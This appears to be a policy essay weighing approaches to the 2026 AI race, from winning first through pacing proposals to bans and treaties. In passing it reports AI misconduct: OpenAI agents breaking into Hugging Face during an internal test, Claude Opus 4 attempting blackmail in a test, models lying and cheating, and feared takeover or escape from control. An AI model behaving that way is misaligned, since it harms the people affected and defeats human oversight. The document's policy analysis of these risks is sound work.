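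Sacks's complaint about queues is harder to dismiss. He objects that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can make good profits and still be slow. Amodei concedes that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements". Congress could reduce the risk of delay by giving the testing agency a deadline, though a short deadline might lead to poor testing.

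### What delay costs

Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. On 6 November 2026 he said he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence and that only foolish leaders would refuse the wealth it brings (Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). Vance had said in Paris that restricting AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

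One argument for winning first is that AI will bring large benefits and a guardrail that slows development postpones them, so to be justified, the guardrail must prevent more harm than the delay causes. For example, if AI leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, getting it three months later means 3,000 people die whom it would have saved.

That conclusion is hard to dispute, but people disagree about the size of the two harms. Suppose AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years unless a disaster ended them. A three-month delay gives up one two-hundredth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about half a percentage point. If only the next ten years count, that threshold rises to about 2.5 points. It falls if the disaster would also destroy things people already have, including their lives.

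Someone who puts the whole risk at a tenth of a percentage point should therefore reject the delay, at least if lost benefits are all that is at stake. Sacks seems to think along these lines. In May 2025, before the Hugging Face breach, he said that loss of control was a legitimate worry but that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. The breach evidently didn't change his mind, since CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying afterward that the fears were becoming "a panic".

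Hospitals and businesses could also keep finding uses for existing models while new ones are delayed, so the loss would be smaller than in the simple calculation.

### Which guardrails the camp accepts

Few people in this camp reject every guardrail. Sacks said in March 2026 that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, and he thought many Democrats would also like a single national framework (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that he had earlier complained about a "patchwork" of state laws.

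When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He wrote that they were at the frontier, so they could slow down without a law, and that fear of lawsuits already gave them good business reasons to do so (The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, which would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one. Sacks may have expected the companies to slow only a little, or he may object more to the government's power than to the delay.

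Some company leaders also prefer to let each developer set its own pace. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need that September for an industry-wide slowdown. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), and thought alignment could come to limit how fast Meta scales up its models. He and Amodei could therefore agree that safety should sometimes set the pace but disagree about whether all developers must follow it.

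Trump's position moved during the autumn. In September he called the fear of AI a bigger hoax than climate change and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could step in if necessary, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп*. At the end of the month he signed an accord with technology companies that provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and board committees. By 14 October he was telling a rally in Arizona that super intelligence could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it (1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described as a new move for him. He gave no details. Neither the accord's audits nor his remarks about watching the technology limit how fast it develops.

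Bessent has given a reason to want both the lead and some guardrails. He said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China were leading. On this view, winning comes first because it lets the winner set the terms. In November he added that keeping humans in charge of major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That guardrail is easier to accept because it doesn't require either country to slow its research.

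The administration has also slowed American companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos came back online for limited use after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had made significant progress in its work with the government. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, was still unavailable. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) noted that the government could now limit how fast American labs move. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that competitive pressure had helped drive AI's rapid progress.

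Decisions of this kind can delay a model as much as a testing law would, and they give companies less warning of what they must do. They could also encourage a different sort of capture, in which companies compete for officials' favour. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim wanted Congress to act rather than leave the White House to improvise the rules. He suspected that Trump's supporters would be less happy for a Democratic president to have this much discretion.

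## The case for slowing down together while staying ahead

Several heads of leading AI companies share Amodei's view that nobody can end the race but the companies in it could agree to slow down. The idea predates the present dispute. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that developers collectively limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies pressed for limits. At the end of July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of the main AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asking for a way to moderate AI development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had shared safety limits. The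 same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build something that could wipe out humanity within the decade.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed his proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis's support didn't visibly slow Google's releases that autumn.

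### Three steps towards a slower race

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet deceive people much or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. In September he warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

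His first step is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

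The evaluators are meant to make the agreements believable. In the assurance game described earlier, a company held back only if it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would do the same. An evaluator inside each company could give the others that confidence without revealing anyone's trade secrets.

Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation. The National reported that he has asked Congress to pass three bills that he says would tighten the controls on chips and equipment. If the controls work, Chinese developers will slow down whether or not they agree to.

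This makes the third step harder. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place, unless it fears an accident more than losing. By the logic of Stafford and colleagues' model, export controls could also encourage China to gamble if they leave it close enough to catch up, or discourage it if they put it much further behind.

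### Five principles for a law

In June 2026 Amodei and Anthropic wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Outsiders would test any model trained with computing power above a certain amount, and the government could block or reverse its release. By 30 November Amodei wanted regulators to step in earlier, during training and when a company uses a model internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late.

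Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains what each would require of frontier companies, the only ones it would cover:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and they would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
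3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

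Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he hasn't proposed any values. He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The blogger thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the first two principles would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test would change little by itself. The power to block a model would change much more, though its effect would depend on what counts as an unacceptable risk. A regulator would have to decide that under pressure from the companies and from the people who most fear China.

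### What a waiting period would do

In recursive self-improvement, the time between models can shrink if each model is better at AI research than the last. AI cannot yet build its successors without people, but Amodei thinks it may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He believes waiting between models would stop the process from accelerating out of control.

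As a simplified example, suppose a new model takes eight months to build at today's pace, and each model doubles the pace of research once it is used for research. If researchers have to wait three months before using a new model, they continue working with the help of older ones in the meantime.

| Model | Month finished with no wait | Month finished with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 |
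| Second | 12 | 13.5 |
| Third | 14 | 17 |
| Fourth | 15 | 19 |
| Fifth | 15.5 | 20.5 |

Without a wait, the gap between models halves each time. In theory, every later model would arrive before month 16, though in practice something such as chips or time for experiments would run out first. With the wait, the fifth model arrives five months later, and people have three months to study each model before it helps build others.

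But the gaps still shrink, from 5.5 months to 1.5, because the older models that keep working are getting better. A fixed wait slows the process but doesn't cap it, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than whether it starts at 60 days or 90. Five months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so his plan probably also needs the capability thresholds, which are its least developed part.

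Exempting safety work gives the wait a second purpose, because safety researchers could use the new model for three months before anyone used it to make AI more capable. This requires someone to separate safety work from capability work, but a better tool for understanding models can serve both. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that under the voluntary 14-day version Anthropic has adopted, the company itself decides which work counts as safety work. A developer might also avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none of which produces a "much more capable" model.

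The value of a wait also depends on how much of the recent acceleration AI has caused. Amodei thinks AI's help in building its successors is the main cause. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Both men could be right about their own companies. If Pachocki's account fits the whole industry, a wait would restrain only the smaller cause for now.

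Nobody knows whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI could do the research alone. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for an explosion, a lasting increase in speed, or gains that quickly fizzle out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes a 60% chance of acceleration and describes another part of its model as involving a fair amount of guesswork. If progress fizzled out, the waits would still give people time to test each model, but the same delay would prevent a smaller danger.

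### OpenAI's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so they want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow.

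Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Pachocki had proposed a common ceiling eight days earlier. He suggested that developers might, for example, have to find an alternative to the current method of reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour before going beyond that ceiling.

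OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). OpenAI's published scores are logarithms of perplexity, and they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to choosing among about 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to about two equally likely tokens, but he doesn't know what they would be.

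A single number would make an agreement easier to write, but this one has serious weaknesses:

- OpenAI measured it on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the scores or compare them directly with those of models tested on other text.
- Training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage.
- A model's perplexity doesn't tell anyone whether it is safe.

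Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data and that the measure can miss later training, so he wants to combine several measures. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

The two companies differ mainly over who should decide. Amodei wants the law to bind every frontier company. Altman and Brockman instead propose standards that the developers agree on, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. An agreement that nobody checks wouldn't solve either problem.

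One argument for OpenAI's approach is that companies can act before Congress does. In September Altman said they needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, and that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run likely to make its models much more capable (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

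### The race to the top

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. He calls this a race to the top. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell those companies why. He says the other companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and the press can apply similar pressure.

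Rival AI companies have copied one another's safety commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and other leading companies then published their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators the same day Amodei made that promise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's public models and published the results.

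It's harder to tell what made them do it. By September 2026 OpenAI had the Hugging Face breach to answer for, so it had its own reasons to accept evaluators. The evidence about recruits comes from Amodei, who gives no figures beyond the thousands of candidates Anthropic has hired. thezvi worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

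Publicity can also discourage openness. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4, including a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer. An Anthropic manager said the company shared its safety standards to pressure every developer. But the report provoked a backlash, and Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* warned that other companies might become less open. That spring, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Developers can also copy each other's carelessness, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

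The race to the top probably works best for visible practices that require companies to give up little, such as publishing a safety policy. A company that stops training may lose its place in the race. Amodei himself wants a law to enforce pacing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risks early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms with them.

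On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can remove information in narrow categories. METR can then object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

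Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic and some evaluators reached these terms after a dispute. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

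The companies feared that evaluators would leak their secrets to rivals, and they have some reason to worry. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But the details a company most wants to hide, such as how it trains a model, can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the model's risks.

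OpenAI has offered narrower access. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each group the material it needs for its own investigation. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

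OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access.

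Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He added that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is a good reason not to treat METR's presence as proof that Anthropic is safe. Checking a pacing agreement should be easier, because an evaluator would mainly need to know when training began and whether anyone had used a new model during its waiting period.

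### Objections and replies

Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for a slower race while helping to speed it up. thezvi argues that Anthropic's rivals copy its pace as well as its safety practices, which does more harm than good if those practices are inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but says a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards. He also says this race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and thezvi replies that Anthropic could then set an example from second place.

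Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, he says it held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. He also believes the industry would be more dangerous without Anthropic, but nobody can test that.

Both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, as the Washington Post noted in a report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still race until there is one, so this need not be hypocrisy. But the continued releases do make their calls for a slowdown weak evidence of how much each would slow down alone.

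A related complaint is that each company judges its own readiness. Tech Trenches observes that outsiders never saw the original schedule for the training run Anthropic says it has delayed, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and wants regulators to have the final say. In the meantime, METR's staff could presumably check the dates, but they have no power to stop the run.

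The worry that incumbents would write the rules applies to pacing because the leaders stay in the lead if every company slows down by the same amount. Amodei presents it as an advantage that developers could slow down without sacrificing their commercial position, but a company that is behind may see the same plan as a way to keep it behind. Capability thresholds would be fairer to that company, because a developer below the threshold could keep catching up while the leaders waited.

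The last objection is that the plan is too weak for the danger it is meant to address. Amodei's warning about the internet covers March to September 2027. Congress might not have passed a law by then, and he admits legislation can take time. If the danger is that close, a few months' delay between models seems a small response.

Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that careful developers can make the risk very small. He rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on China. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part, since the other two would still count against it.

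Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. He wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise in time that he was wrong.

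## The case for stopping the race by ban or treaty

Amodei's plan rests on the assumption that a developer can win the race safely if everyone goes slowly enough. Supporters of a ban think no developer can win it safely. They say nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so guardrails that let developers keep moving towards one would only delay a disaster.

### The Manhattan Trap

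In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build such AI, using the assumptions of those who favour the race.

They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. They also grant that governments understand the stakes and act rationally, putting their own survival first.

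On these assumptions, an American project gives China a reason to attack. China would see that it was about to lose its ability to deter the United States, and it might strike data centres and chip factories while it still could, gambling that a limited attack wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to escape this danger, and none of them helps much:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing to build it, and America has no need to get there first.
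- America might hide the project. But it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see.
- China might expect to win. But then the race is so close that America has no time to spare for safety.

America loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the technology, but keeping it secret gives China more reason to attack.

Even if no war came, America would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that owned it. Methods that controlled one version might fail on the next, and a sudden leap in capability would leave engineers little time to develop new ones. A race would also pull researchers away from control work. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage should think a loss of control both more likely and more damaging, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

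Even a well-controlled system would give immense power to the few people who ran it, perhaps one company or part of the security services. Nobody else in America could resist them, which would make a coup much easier. Winning the race could therefore end liberal democracy in America, even though the usual reason for racing is to protect it from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do the same, compared with two thirds in the earlier example. The threshold is low mainly because they value mutual restraint at 10.

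### Which assumptions matter most

The conclusion depends most on a country preferring mutual restraint to winning alone. A government might value winning alone at more than 10 if it wants to dominate others, and not just survive, or if it thinks the three dangers are small. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much the odds matter. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, and it considers that as bad as losing control. America will then race, despite the danger to humanity. But if a treaty cut the chance of China building one to 5%, America would be safer holding back.

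A race is less certain to lead to war than the argument suggests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Still, either country might risk war if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as America did in the Cuban missile crisis. The same disbelief that makes leaders less likely to start a war over superintelligence also makes them less likely to sign a treaty against it.

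The political scientist James Fearon doubts the military assumption, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If he is right, much of the reason for a preventive war disappears, and so does the strongest reason to race. Companies would still compete for customers, though, and Bessent would still want better models than the attackers have. The Manhattan Trap is therefore a good answer to the belief that the winner takes everything, but a much weaker one to ordinary commercial or defensive reasons for racing.

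### A statement, a treaty and a bill

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is the least detailed of the three main proposals. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the ban.

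The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Prince Harry, Meghan and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. An undated count on the statement's website gives 71,390 signatures. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% of Americans agreed with the call and only 5% supported the status quo.

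A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to carry out such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base its limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
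| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² | Inspectors from both America and China must approve it on site |
| Training below 10²² | No approval needed |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit for a new model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. Under the limits, people could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

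Countries would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a facility open to inspectors. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a banned model on a cluster too small to declare would be slow.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that takes a small cluster two years now would take the same cluster less than three months two years from now. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance general AI, with exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

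America and China would lead a council that other countries could join, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems. If a country kept breaking the rules, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its AI project.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for this treaty. They thought it would work if governments adopted it in 2025, before AI could do much of the research needed to build its successors. They warned that governments acting later would also have to control how people use existing models. If Amodei is right about what happened in the summer of 2026, a treaty that mainly limits training may already be too weak.

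The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

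Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in November. On 30 November it was still a proposal, and Casar was using Amodei's second essay to promote it.

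### Cheating, lost benefits and legal definitions

Critics of a ban say a country could promise to stop and then continue in secret. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

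Scher and colleagues agree that America shouldn't stop alone. They estimated in 2025 that stopping alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop American developers first and then direct the government to seek agreements abroad. Export controls could slow China in the meantime, but they wouldn't bind it to the ban.

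Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors don't have to catch every violation. A country that fears superintelligence would cheat only if it thought its rival was cheating, so it needs just enough evidence to trust the other side. This argument works if the countries share that fear, but not if one of them still wants to win the race.

Roussel tests whether countries might want a moratorium for selfish reasons. In the model, each of two countries either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. With two equally capable, hostile countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the result depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be:

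| Harm of a catastrophe, compared with the benefit of winning safely | Stable result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times as large | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times as large | Both race or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times as large | Both pause |

A lead makes agreement harder because the country that is behind has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses. If one country is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning when both race, the other will agree to pause only if it thinks the harm is at least 2.8 times the benefit.

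The model may overstate the benefits of pausing. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and if it does, the result is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might end before anyone has solved the safety problem. Roussel also argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but the evidence is mostly expert warnings, polls and new safety institutes. Trump's promise at the UN to encourage the technology suggests otherwise. Two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

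A ban also gives up benefits that could be enormous. In the earlier example of 50 years of steady benefits, removing a 10% risk of disaster would justify a delay of about five years, so a 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 40 percentage points. Supporters of a long halt can reply that extinction would also destroy everything people already have and prevent later generations from existing. Their case for waiting decades depends heavily on counting those losses. As with shorter delays, people could keep using today's models, but the ban on research would delay some useful inventions.

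Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the race is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

Another difficulty is deciding what the law should ban. The Sanders–Casar press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. But a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* also covers AI that can "match" people across a broad range of tasks. Prosecutors could argue that some existing models already do this. Trump has added to the confusion by ordering officials to call all AI "super intelligence".

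Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a good reason to take superintelligence seriously, but a court couldn't use it to decide which models are illegal.

The MIRI treaty largely avoids the problem of proving what a model could do. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build one. Inspectors can therefore count training operations instead. However, the treaty would ban some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one that needed little computing power.

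### Can careful development make the risk small?

Supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing agree that AI developers are moving too fast and that outsiders should check their work. They can also agree on how dangerous AI is now. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

Amodei thinks careful development can make that risk small, so he would let companies continue as their safety work improves. In his second essay, quoted by Common Dreams, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues disagree because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. They point out that developers still can't stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks.

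Amodei's waiting periods would give safety researchers first use of each new model, but Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can solve the problem. A weak model may not be able to do the research, and a model strong enough to do it might already be unsafe. They think automated safety research might work if companies were much more careful, but they would not risk human survival on it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think regulators would fail by judging models one at a time, because scientists can't reliably predict what dangers a model might pose later. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". A reliable way to predict those dangers would help Amodei's case, since regulators could then block only the dangerous models. Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose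 to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

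## The case that the race between the US and China is overstated

Some researchers think it is wrong, or at least unproven, that China is aiming for superintelligence, though they accept that American companies are racing one another and that the American and Chinese governments are rivals. Supporters of winning first, of pacing and of a ban often assume that China is trying to build superintelligence before America does. If the researchers are right, America risks less by holding back than Bessent and Sacks fear. They also warn that a government may start a race because it believes one is already under way.

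### How talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of talking about a race separately from those of an actual race. A government that thinks it is in a race will see each precaution as falling behind. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on that paper to warn that countries may then drop any consideration that seems to slow them down, and that research groups may stop cooperating on safety.

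Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric about a race also reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 talk *AGI* quoted the phrase "China's first-mover advantage" from the State Council's 2017 plan.

The assurance game described earlier shows how a false belief could become true. Each side in that game holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. Suppose two governments are each 75% confident, so both hold back. Then alarming speeches reduce one government's confidence to 60%. Racing is now worth 2.6 to it and restraint only 2.4, so it races. The other government sees this and races too.

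If the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, calmer language would change little.

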